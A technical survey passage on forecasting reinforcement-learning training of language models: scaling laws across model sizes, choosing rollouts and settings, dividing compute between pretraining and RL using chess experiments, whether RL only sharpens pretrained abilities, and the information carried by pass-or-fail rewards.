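Before a large pretraining run, a developer can use small runs to forecast how well the model will perform, how large it should be, and which settings to use. In RL, developers cannot predict these things for a new set-up from the early part of one run, so several studies have varied the model size, settings or tasks and tried to predict larger runs from smaller ones. This works fairly well for choosing a model size and settings, provided that developers repeat the small runs for each new kind of task. Forecasting performance is harder because it requires a measure that changes smoothly with compute, and a forecast made for one kind of task predicts performance on other kinds poorly.

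### Performance across model sizes

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They trained both base models and versions already tuned to follow instructions, used the same GRPO settings for every size, and ran each configuration three times.

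The performance measure was "test loss", defined as 1 minus the pass rate on 500 held-out problems. A model that solves 60% of the problems has a test loss of 0.40. Unlike pretraining loss, which registers very small improvements, test loss changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right or back. It also depends on how hard the chosen problems are.

The formula is

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = Kmax ÷ (1 + N₀/N)

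- L is the test loss after C FLOP of RL on a model with N parameters.
- k(N) is the learning efficiency, or how steeply the loss falls as compute grows.
- E(N) sets the height of the line for each model size.
- Kmax is the limit that k approaches in very large models, and N₀ is the size at which k reaches half that limit.

For the base models, a fit to the six smaller sizes gave a Kmax of 0.152 and an N₀ of 17.4 billion. The table shows what these values imply.

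| Parameters | k | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% | 8 million-fold |
| 14 billion | 0.068 | 14% | 28,000-fold |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% | 1,100-fold |
| 72 billion (forecast) | 0.122 | 25% | 290-fold |
| No limit on size | 0.152 | 30% | 96-fold |

The forecast for the 72-billion-parameter model was good. A second fit, which uses the early part of training at every size, gives a k of 0.114 for that model. For the instruction-tuned version, both fits give 0.103. But the method forecasts only the slope, which is how fast the model improves once training has begun. The study has no formula for E(N), so a forecaster needs some results from training the large model to place its line and predict how good it will be.

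Learning efficiency rises more slowly at larger sizes. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises k by 55%, while going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by 24%. According to the formula, no model could improve on the 72-billion model's k by more than another 24%. That limit is uncertain because the formula levels off whatever the data, and Qwen2.5 has no larger model to test it on. The 72-billion base model still finished with the best pass rate, 61%, compared with 54% at 32 billion and 34% at 7 billion.

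Tan and colleagues also trained four Llama 3 models, and the same formula fitted them well with different constants. Kmax was 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.13 to 0.14 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models. Because k is an exponent, such differences greatly change the compute needed. Based on the fits to early training, halving the loss would take about 830 times as much compute for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 8,500 times as much for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer could reuse the formula for a new family of models but would have to measure the constants again.

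The formula has no ceiling, so it implies that the loss keeps falling towards zero, whereas the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues levels off. An appendix to the Qwen study reconciles the two by fitting an S-shaped curve to the same runs and treating the straight line as an approximation to its steepest part. Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified theoretical model, in which training makes the language model more likely to choose reasoning strategies that work. Over a short enough stretch, both a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute closely match the result. A good fit to the middle of a run is therefore weak evidence about what happens later.

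The runs were also small. The charts in the version Tan and colleagues published in 2026 cover roughly 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP. Even the lowest compute estimate for DeepSeek's R1-Zero is about 60 times the top of that range.

### Finding a measure that changes smoothly

Choosing a measure was already a problem before reasoning models. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) trained small networks to play video games and found that average return, the total reward in an episode, can rise unevenly with compute. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little additional skill. A bend in the curve of return against compute may therefore reflect the scoring rules rather than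 a change in how fast the agent learns.

Their solution was to measure performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average return. If reaching a return of 15 takes at least 1e16 FLOP, every agent with that return has an intrinsic performance of 1e16, however much compute its own training took. This makes the best achievable performance a straight line against compute by definition, so researchers can study how model size and amount of training trade off. But researchers cannot use it to predict a return that no agent has yet reached, because nobody knows how much compute that return takes.

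For some games, Hilton and colleagues found an ordinary measure that behaved almost as well. In CoinRun, the agent either gets the coin or fails, much as a language model either solves a mathematics problem or fails. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.40 on the easy version and 0.48 on the hard one, so halving the ratio took four to six times as much compute. A power law in this ratio is mathematically the same as the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. This form works only if more compute can eventually bring the failure rate close to zero, which is doubtful for a language model trained on a fixed set of problems.

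Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used Elo ratings to score agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and explores dungeons. They put the final agent from each training run into a league, along with one that acts at random. In every pairing, the agent with the higher return on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win. Each pair was compared on 1,024 reserved levels. They used a statistical model to convert the win rates into ratings, with the random agent set at zero.

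The best agent's rating rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead of that size wins roughly 80% of comparisons. The researchers fitted these trends to runs of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP and tested them at 10 and 100 times the largest budget.

| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1e18 FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 points |
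| StarPilot | 1e19 FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 1e18 FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 points |
| Craftax | 1e19 FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 points |

Average return did much worse. In StarPilot, it fitted the small runs but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit the small runs.

The Elo forecasts at 1e19 FLOP were about 80 points too high in both games, equivalent to overestimating the compute by a little more than a factor of two. That is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the Craftax line showed signs of flattening. Among agents of the size the researchers had predicted to be best, going from 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP added 210 points in StarPilot and only 123 in Craftax. Hilton and colleagues had a similar problem with Dota 2, where a rating much like Elo followed a power law except at the highest skill levels. They suggest that their family of models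 may have had a maximum attainable rating.

Elo ratings also have no fixed meaning outside the league. A 200-point lead means that one agent usually does better than another, but it doesn't indicate whether either can do a particular job, which forecasters often want to know.

The same method would not be easy to apply to language models on pass-or-fail tasks. If two models each attempt every task once, the better model's win rate is one half plus half the difference in their pass rates. Improving the pass rate from 50% to 60% gives a win rate of 55% against the earlier model, and so does improving it from 90% to 100%. The rating would contain no more information than the pass rates. Comparing pass rates over many attempts at each task would give finer distinctions but take more compute.

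Even a smooth measure can miss part of what RL changes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared pass@1, a model's success rate on a single attempt, with pass@1024, the share of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its pass@1 on AIME 2024 but lowered its pass@1024. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. A forecast based only on pass@1 could therefore be wrong about the range of problems a model can solve, even if it correctly predicts the model's reliability.

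### Choosing a model size

In the Qwen experiments, larger models generally did better than smaller ones with the same RL compute, but the 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion one early on. With the same compute, the smaller model can process 2.25 times as many tokens and so take more training steps. The larger model's loss fell faster, so it later overtook the smaller one. The best model size for a short run can therefore be smaller than the best size for a long one, as in pretraining.

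These comparisons leave out pretraining compute, which is higher for the larger model. Shen and colleagues include it in a joint scaling law for pretraining and RL.

The game-playing experiments measured the best size more directly. Hilton and colleagues fitted the formula

I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^a + (Ec/E)^b

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other letters are positive constants. If compute is proportional to N × E, the best model size grows as compute to the power b ÷ (a + b). When a and b are equal, the exponent is 0.5, which matches the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found for pretraining.

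The fitted exponents ranged from about 0.40 to 0.80 across the tasks, so a hundredfold increase in compute called for a model between 6 and 40 times as large. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking these values literally, partly because they did not tune the learning rate separately for each budget. They could not rule out that careful measurement would give 0.5 for every task. The training needed at a given model size varied far more. To use compute efficiently, a network needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on a simple digit-recognition task.

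Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings more carefully and ran equal-compute sweeps like those used in pretraining. The exponents were 0.44 for StarPilot and 0.43 for Craftax. At ten times the largest fitted budget, the predicted size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. The 31% error lowered performance by only 8 Elo points, because performance changes slowly around the best size. The Craftax run at 1e19 FLOP, with its size chosen this way, scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark; the previous best was 20.6%. It used about 34 times as many frames of play as the earlier agent, so the choice of size does not explain all of the improvement.

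However, the best model size did not grow steadily over one range of compute in Craftax. The larger of two models was ahead at 1e14 FLOP, behind at 3e14 and ahead again at 1e15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the rules of the game. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which earns rewards. Later they learn to reach the dungeon, which earns more, and they stop fighting because the dungeon door on the first level is open whether or not they fight. An agent that replaces one skill with another needs less capacity than one that keeps both, so the smaller model benefits from seeing more data for the same compute. The success rates for the two skills fit this account, although other explanations are possible.

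They argue from this that arbitrary RL environments need not have scaling laws. Because an RL agent generates its own data, one source of reward can draw it away from another. A different algorithm might avoid the problem. The reversal also occurred only at small budgets, and the researchers forecast Craftax well after excluding the 1e14 FLOP runs. So the case is better evidence that a scaling law can fail over a limited range of compute than that RL is unpredictable in general. But a forecaster whose small runs all fell within such a range would still get the trend badly wrong.

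### Choosing settings and dividing rollouts

Predicting good batch sizes and learning rates worked about as well as predicting model size. Zheng and colleagues searched over both at budgets up to 1e16 FLOP and extrapolated the trend to choose settings for 1e17 FLOP. The chosen settings achieved 99% of the best return in StarPilot and 98% in Craftax. The best batch size grew about 2.5-fold per tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and 1.8-fold in Craftax, while the best learning rate changed little.

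Language models add a choice that pretraining does not have, which is how many times to attempt each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count compute in rollouts:

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of prompts in a batch, n is the number of rollouts per prompt and M is the number of updates. With a million rollouts and 32 prompts per batch, a developer could make about 1,950 updates with 16 rollouts per prompt, or only 61 updates with 512.

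They used about 120,000 H200-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the main experiments, they chose an easy set of mathematics problems, which the original model solved 30–60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most about 6% of the time. They varied B from 32 to 1,024 and n from 8 to 2,048, within limits on the total batch size.

The best number of rollouts per prompt, n, rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with a small n improved quickly at first but stopped improving sooner. With 32 prompts per batch on the easy set, the best n levelled off at 512, far above the usual 8 or 16, and raising n as high as 2,048 did not help. On the hard set, the best n levelled off at a smaller value because many of the extra rollouts went to problems the model still could not solve. The number of prompts per batch mattered less, especially on the easy set.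 The resulting advice is to choose n from the fitted curve, use the smallest batch of prompts that trains stably, and use the remaining compute for updates.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern over a narrower range of 4 to 32 rollouts per group. With a 7-billion-parameter model, small groups were better at low budgets and large groups at high ones. Khatri and colleagues, however, found that the number of rollouts per prompt made little difference when the total batch size stayed the same. The mix of problems may explain some of this disagreement. On the easy set, changing n moved the score by 9.2% and changing B moved it by 1.9%, but on the hard set the effects were 3.1% and 2.2%.

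The curve for n is less general than a pretraining law. It levels off at different points for different models and datasets, so developers have to measure it again for each combination. The curve also depends on what they want to improve. Large groups mainly helped the model get all four attempts right on easy problems and at least one right on hard problems. When the total batch size was fixed, the best n on the hard set did not rise steadily with the number of updates.

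The curve also applies only when training is stable, which required different recipes for the easy and hard problems. For the easy problems, the researchers added terms that kept the model's answers varied and stopped it from moving too far from the original model, but the same terms made training unstable on the hard problems.

Using the same number of rollouts for every prompt is not the most efficient choice. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) tests a method that makes a few trial attempts at each prompt and continues only with those likely to be informative. With 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, it reached GRPO's best accuracy using 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts. With 16, it used 1.3 to 1.4 times fewer for two of the four model sizes and saved almost none for the other two. A forecast that assumes equal rollouts per prompt would therefore overestimate how much compute a developer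 using this method needs.

### Repeated data and other tasks

Developers can reuse problems many times before performance suffers. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed while shrinking the set of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final test loss, but using each one 100 times led to clear overfitting. If the total was about 50,000 problems, the size of the full set, 25 repeats would need about 2,000 different problems and 100 repeats about 500. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also saw overfitting when they trained on 500 problems with 512 rollouts per prompt, but not when they trained on 6,000 problems. These experiments used little compute, so they do not show how many repeats would cause overfitting in a much longer run.

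Forecasts transfer much less well to other kinds of tasks. The Qwen models that Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics also improved on other mathematics tests, easy and hard. Their scores barely changed on coding and science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Test loss on mathematics fell predictably throughout, so a forecaster who used it as a measure of general ability would have predicted progress that did not happen.

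Whether training on one task helps or harms another can also depend on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training improved its coding, but did not help on every other task.

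Difficulty matters even within mathematics. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, it became much worse at easier ones. Using easier problems for half of the training set mostly prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hard problems.

Longer tasks may need more training to reach the same performance. Hilton and colleagues tested this on the digit-recognition task by varying how far ahead the algorithm counted rewards when it judged an action. The training needed to reach a 1% failure rate was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to that horizon. Once the horizon is long, doubling it would roughly double the training needed, without changing how the best model size grows with compute. However, each digit was independent of the last, and the agent did not have to explore to find a reward. A software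 agent that works for hours depends on its own earlier steps and may rarely succeed at first, so its training needs could grow faster with task length.

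## Dividing a compute budget between pretraining and RL

A developer that uses more compute for pretraining has less left for RL, but a better pretrained model also gains more from RL. Shen and colleagues measured this trade-off on small language models trained to play chess. The best RL share rose with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% in one set of runs. A forecaster can use the direction of that result but not the percentages. The best split also depends on whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve after pretraining, which researchers still dispute.

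### Why chess

Repeating pretraining and RL many times would take too much compute with ordinary language models. Their pretraining data is also so large and varied that researchers can't tell which skills a model had before RL. Chess makes both problems easier. Models with tens of millions of parameters can play reasonably well, researchers can choose which games a model learns from, and a program can check every move. The models use only 81 tokens, so researchers can also calculate the probability of each legal move.

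Shen and colleagues pretrained the models on human games from the chess website Lichess, then fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, which list several ways the game might continue before giving an answer. In RL, the models solved puzzles with one correct line of play, and a rollout earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

The pretrained models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. The main RL experiments used four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million), each with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all.

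### The joint law

The study's formula predicts performance from both stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the pass rate on held-out puzzles of medium difficulty.
- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games that the model has not seen.
- C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 1e20 FLOP.
- f(L) is the predicted pass rate when RL compute equals the reference amount.
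- g(N, T) is the slope, or the gain in pass rate for each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T.

The formula uses a straight line to approximate the middle of the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues use, because most of the chess runs were too short to determine a ceiling.

The next table shows what the published constants imply. The slopes come from comparing the fits at 1e19 and 1e20 FLOP.

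| Pretraining loss | Pass rate after 1e20 FLOP of RL | Gain per tenfold increase in RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 14% | 2.6 points |
| 0.50 | 24% | 3.8 points |
| 0.45 | 43% | 5.5 points |

A model with a loss of 0.55 would need several thousand times as much RL compute to match one with a loss of 0.50.

Models with lower loss almost always performed better after RL. The absolute rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.93 at 1e16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 1e20. However, the smallest models used less than 1e20 FLOP, so the 0.99 depends partly on extrapolated lines. Even if every rollout had reached the length limit, 5,000 steps with the 20-million-parameter model would have taken only about 6e18 FLOP, not counting the prompts.

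Models pretrained on more tokens also had a steeper slope, meaning a larger gain per tenfold increase in RL compute (correlation 0.84), though the slope was harder to predict than the level. Ten times as many tokens added roughly 1.7 points to the slope, while ten times as many parameters added between 0.4 and 1.4.

To test the law, Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the other 35. Given only the run's model size and number of tokens, their prediction was typically off by 1.9 points. When they left out all the runs of one model size at a time, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, which was only 3.4 times the size of the next largest.

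### The best split

For each total compute budget, the researchers looked for the split between pretraining and RL with the highest pass rate. With the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the best split rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Weak pretraining limited RL at small budgets, and additional pretraining helped less as budgets grew.

Some of that rise comes from keeping the model small. A 20-million-parameter model eventually gains little from pretraining on more games, so extra compute is better spent on RL. A developer with a larger budget would normally train a larger model, so Shen and colleagues used the joint law to estimate results for many untested combinations of model size, tokens and RL compute. In these estimates, the best RL share rose more slowly, from about 20% when the best model had 50 million parameters to about 28% when it had 680 million.

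When a compute budget is split optimally between pretraining and RL, moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute therefore equals the ratio of the gains from increasing each by the same percentage. If the optimal split gives RL 20% of the compute, the gain from 1% more pretraining compute is four times the gain from 1% more RL compute. If it gives RL 28%, the gain from pretraining is 2.6 times as large.

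The same argument applies to money or GPU-hours if RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. If each RL operation takes three times as much chip time as a pretraining operation, the best share for RL would be roughly 20–28% of GPU-hours, or about 8–12% of FLOP.

The pass rate changes very little near the best split, so the exact share is uncertain, but the range of nearly optimal shares moved upwards as the budget grew. The best share also depends on the metric. RL barely improved pass@16 in the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better way to raise it.

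### Evidence from mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher pass rate after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Because they used only one model size and did not search for the best split, their results support the two relationships in the law but not the RL shares.

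The gain from RL also depends on the kind of pretraining text. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text made the gain from RL on competition problems much larger. Increasing the model size to 4 billion parameters instead improved scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain.

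An earlier study, *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters. It mostly varied one stage at a time, so it does not identify the best split, but it found diminishing returns in both stages. Pretraining gains levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. After fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model's mathematics score, based on the most common of 16 answers, was 8% with 20 billion pretraining tokens, 15% with 80 billion and only 17% with 320 billion.

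Qi and colleagues found that the gains from RL levelled off after about four to eight passes over 100,000 problems, and that RL could lower some scores if the model had no extra pretraining on mathematics. They also divided a fixed set of 100,000 problems between supervised fine-tuning and RL. Giving more problems to fine-tuning helped most on mathematics, while giving more to RL helped most on other tasks.

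The chess law may explain why very long pretraining has limited benefit. If performance after RL follows pretraining loss, its gains should shrink once the loss falls more slowly.

### Extending the chess result to large models

The fitted frontier ends at 1e21 FLOP, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 500,000 times as much. The best RL share rises from 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Under the chess study's rule for model size, that increase in parameters takes about 60 times as much compute, so the share rises by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. Extended in a straight line, it would reach about 53% at Grok 4's scale. This happens to be close to Pope's equal split, but small errors in the fitted shares change it a lot. Fitted shares of 22% and 26% would give 39%, while 18% and 30% would give 68%.

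The law also fails to predict pass rates at large RL budgets. At the lowest pretraining loss the fit allows, about 0.41, it predicts a pass rate of 68% after 1e20 FLOP of RL and about 7 more points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The predicted rate would exceed 100% at roughly 3e24 FLOP, far below the estimates for Grok 4's RL run. Shen and colleagues present the law as a local approximation for this reason.

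Chess differs from ordinary text in ways that affect the split between pretraining and RL. The data exponent in the fitted pretraining law is 0.68 for chess and about 0.28 for language, so loss falls much faster with more data in chess. Chess puzzles also have exact answers and need no knowledge of the world.

A forecaster can reasonably expect the best RL share to rise with the compute budget over some range, since it rises in both the measured runs and the fitted frontier. Commercial developers' RL shares have also grown, though those developers may have had other reasons for increasing them. The evidence for any specific percentage is weaker, and the chess results don't show where the rise stops.

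### Does RL only sharpen the pretrained model?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally, the pretrained model limits what RL can achieve, and developers would need more pretraining to raise that limit. If RL can also teach the model to solve problems it never could before, it can replace more of the pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the first view, often called sharpening, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared pretrained models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more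 problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Even if this view is right, RL may still be able to improve models a lot. In tests of six RL algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more RL would eventually expand the set of problems a model can solve.

Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the pass@k result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that pretrained models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, and proposes counting an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand, and on one benchmark the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems examined.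 The pattern also appeared in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

A stronger objection is that pass@256 combines gains on some problems with losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during RL on a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable.

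They attribute the losses mainly to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a problem, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so further training can't raise it but can make the model's answers less varied. On two harder benchmarks, training from the fifth epoch to the twentieth raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

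When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would provide no learning signal when every rollout fails, but this method still lowers the probability of the failed attempts. Training therefore does not have to lower pass@256. The result is weaker evidence of entirely new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

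Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the model learned before RL. Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, while RL after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts, and 32 may be too few for the original model to overtake the RL-trained one.

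Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining data completely by pretraining small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL did not improve pass@128 on problems in that range, but RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, improved pass@128 on longer problems. RL carried skills over to a new type of story problem only if pretraining had included some simple examples of it, and 1% of the pretraining data was enough.

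In the chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that already ranked there. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why RL strengthens wrong moves. When correct attempts are rare, training may converge on a wrong approach before the model samples a correct one.

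A model can already produce a move that has a 4% probability, since the move would appear at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would have a success rate of about 1 in 16,000. If RL raised each move to 40%, the puzzle's success rate would be 6.4%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that, in reasoning generally, making existing steps more reliable can make long solutions achievable. More reliable steps can therefore look like a new ability when success is measured on whole problems.

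RL can replace some pretraining in this way, but it still needs problems that the model sometimes solves. When there are too few, outside help can provide a starting point. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a few worked solutions from a teacher model before each round of RL. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain came from combining the teacher's solutions with RL, so it does not show that RL alone could have done the same.

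Developers may also do better to use some compute for training between the two stages. Zhang and colleagues found that, with the same compute, training on text close to the RL tasks and then doing RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems. A forecast that divides the budget only between general pretraining and RL could therefore overstate how much RL a developer should do.

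## How much information a pass-or-fail reward carries

RL can build on steps that a pretrained model already takes, but it gets little information from each rollout. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, however long the rollout is, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. For the hypothetical run with 30 billion active parameters, pretraining provides about 13,000 times as much information per FLOP as RL. That figure depends heavily on its assumptions, and the comparison gives all information equal weight, although much of the pretraining text is unrelated to the tasks that developers use RL for.

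### The entropy of a reward

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so less likely outcomes carry more information. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit, 1/4 gives two and 1/8 gives three.

Suppose a model solves a task on a fraction p of its attempts. A success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information per rollout, known as the entropy of the reward:

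h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| One in a million | 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

Rollouts on very easy or very hard tasks provide little information because the result is nearly certain in advance. If a model fails a task 99 times in 100, one more failure is expected. Developers who drop such tasks from training avoid rollouts that provide almost no information.

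A rare success carries much more than one bit, as some researchers point out. A one-in-a-million success carries about 20 bits. But the model needs a million rollouts on average to find one, and the failures add only about 1.4 bits in total. If someone supplies the solution instead, the model gets those 20 bits from a single example. This helps explain why a few worked solutions from a teacher can make RL much more productive on hard problems.

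Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that low pass rates also make training noisy. Most batches contain no success, and when one does, that single success produces a very large update. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of getting a particular token right at least once.

When a problem has one correct answer, the rewards from several rollouts carry less than one bit per rollout. Two rollouts that end in the same answer get the same reward, so the second reward adds no information. If 16 rollouts end in four different answers, their rewards show only which of the four is correct, or that none is. There are five possibilities, so the rewards carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits in total. Sixteen different answers would give at most 4.1 bits.

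### Bits per FLOP

Dwarkesh Patel divides the comparison between pretraining and RL into two parts:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A sample is one token in pretraining and one whole rollout in RL. The next table applies this to the invented run, assuming that each pretraining token provides one useful bit.

| | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 10 trillion tokens | 8.2 million rollouts |
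| Bits per sample | 1 (assumed) | At most 1 |
| Total information | 10 trillion bits (1.25 terabytes) | At most 8.2 million bits (about 1 megabyte) |
| Compute | 1.8e24 FLOP | 2e22 FLOP |
| Bits per FLOP | 5.6e-12 | At most 4.2e-16 |

Dividing the two values in the last row gives about 13,000. The 6N and 8N rules extend this to other runs. If a rollout has T tokens and a pretraining token provides b useful bits, the ratio is

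(b ÷ 6N) ÷ (h ÷ 8NT) = (4/3) × T × b ÷ h

The ratio does not depend on model size. It rises in proportion to rollout length, so it gets worse for RL as tasks get longer. The values below assume a pass rate of 50%. A 10% pass rate would roughly double them, and a 1% pass rate would multiply them by 12.

| Tokens per rollout | 0.1 useful bits per pretraining token | 1 bit | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
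| 1,000 | 130 | 1,300 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,300 | 13,000 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 130,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 million | 130,000 | 1.3 million | 4 million |

Ord's version of the argument, near the bottom of this table, comes from *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He starts from 16 bits per pretraining token, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits, because the model can already predict much of the text from context.

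Ord assumes that RL rollouts for o1-generation models run to over 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take people an hour or two, he guesses about a million tokens, which would give RL roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. He later linked this inefficiency to the shallow RL slope in OpenAI's charts.

John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines used a similar argument in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) to predict that RL needs to change very few weights. He argued that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while the usual RL methods provide a roughly constant amount per rollout. By this count, the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run yielded at most 5.3 million bits, or about 53 bits per GPU-hour.

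Schulman puts the loss on typical training text at around 1 bit per token, a third of Ord's figure. Even that overstates what a model can learn, because some of the loss comes from text that nobody could predict. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The model can't predict the color without knowing about Bob, but it still gets an update from whatever color comes next.

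A model's storage capacity suggests a much lower figure for pretraining. Ord checks his 3 bits by assuming that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and trained on 10 trillion tokens. But Schulman cites research that found networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave room for only 0.2 bits per token. If the invented model has 30 billion parameters in total, it can store 60 billion bits, or 0.006 per token. The ratio then falls from 13,000 to 80. This comparison is unequal because it sets what the model can keep from pretraining against everything that RL rewards could reveal, but it shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a useful bit.

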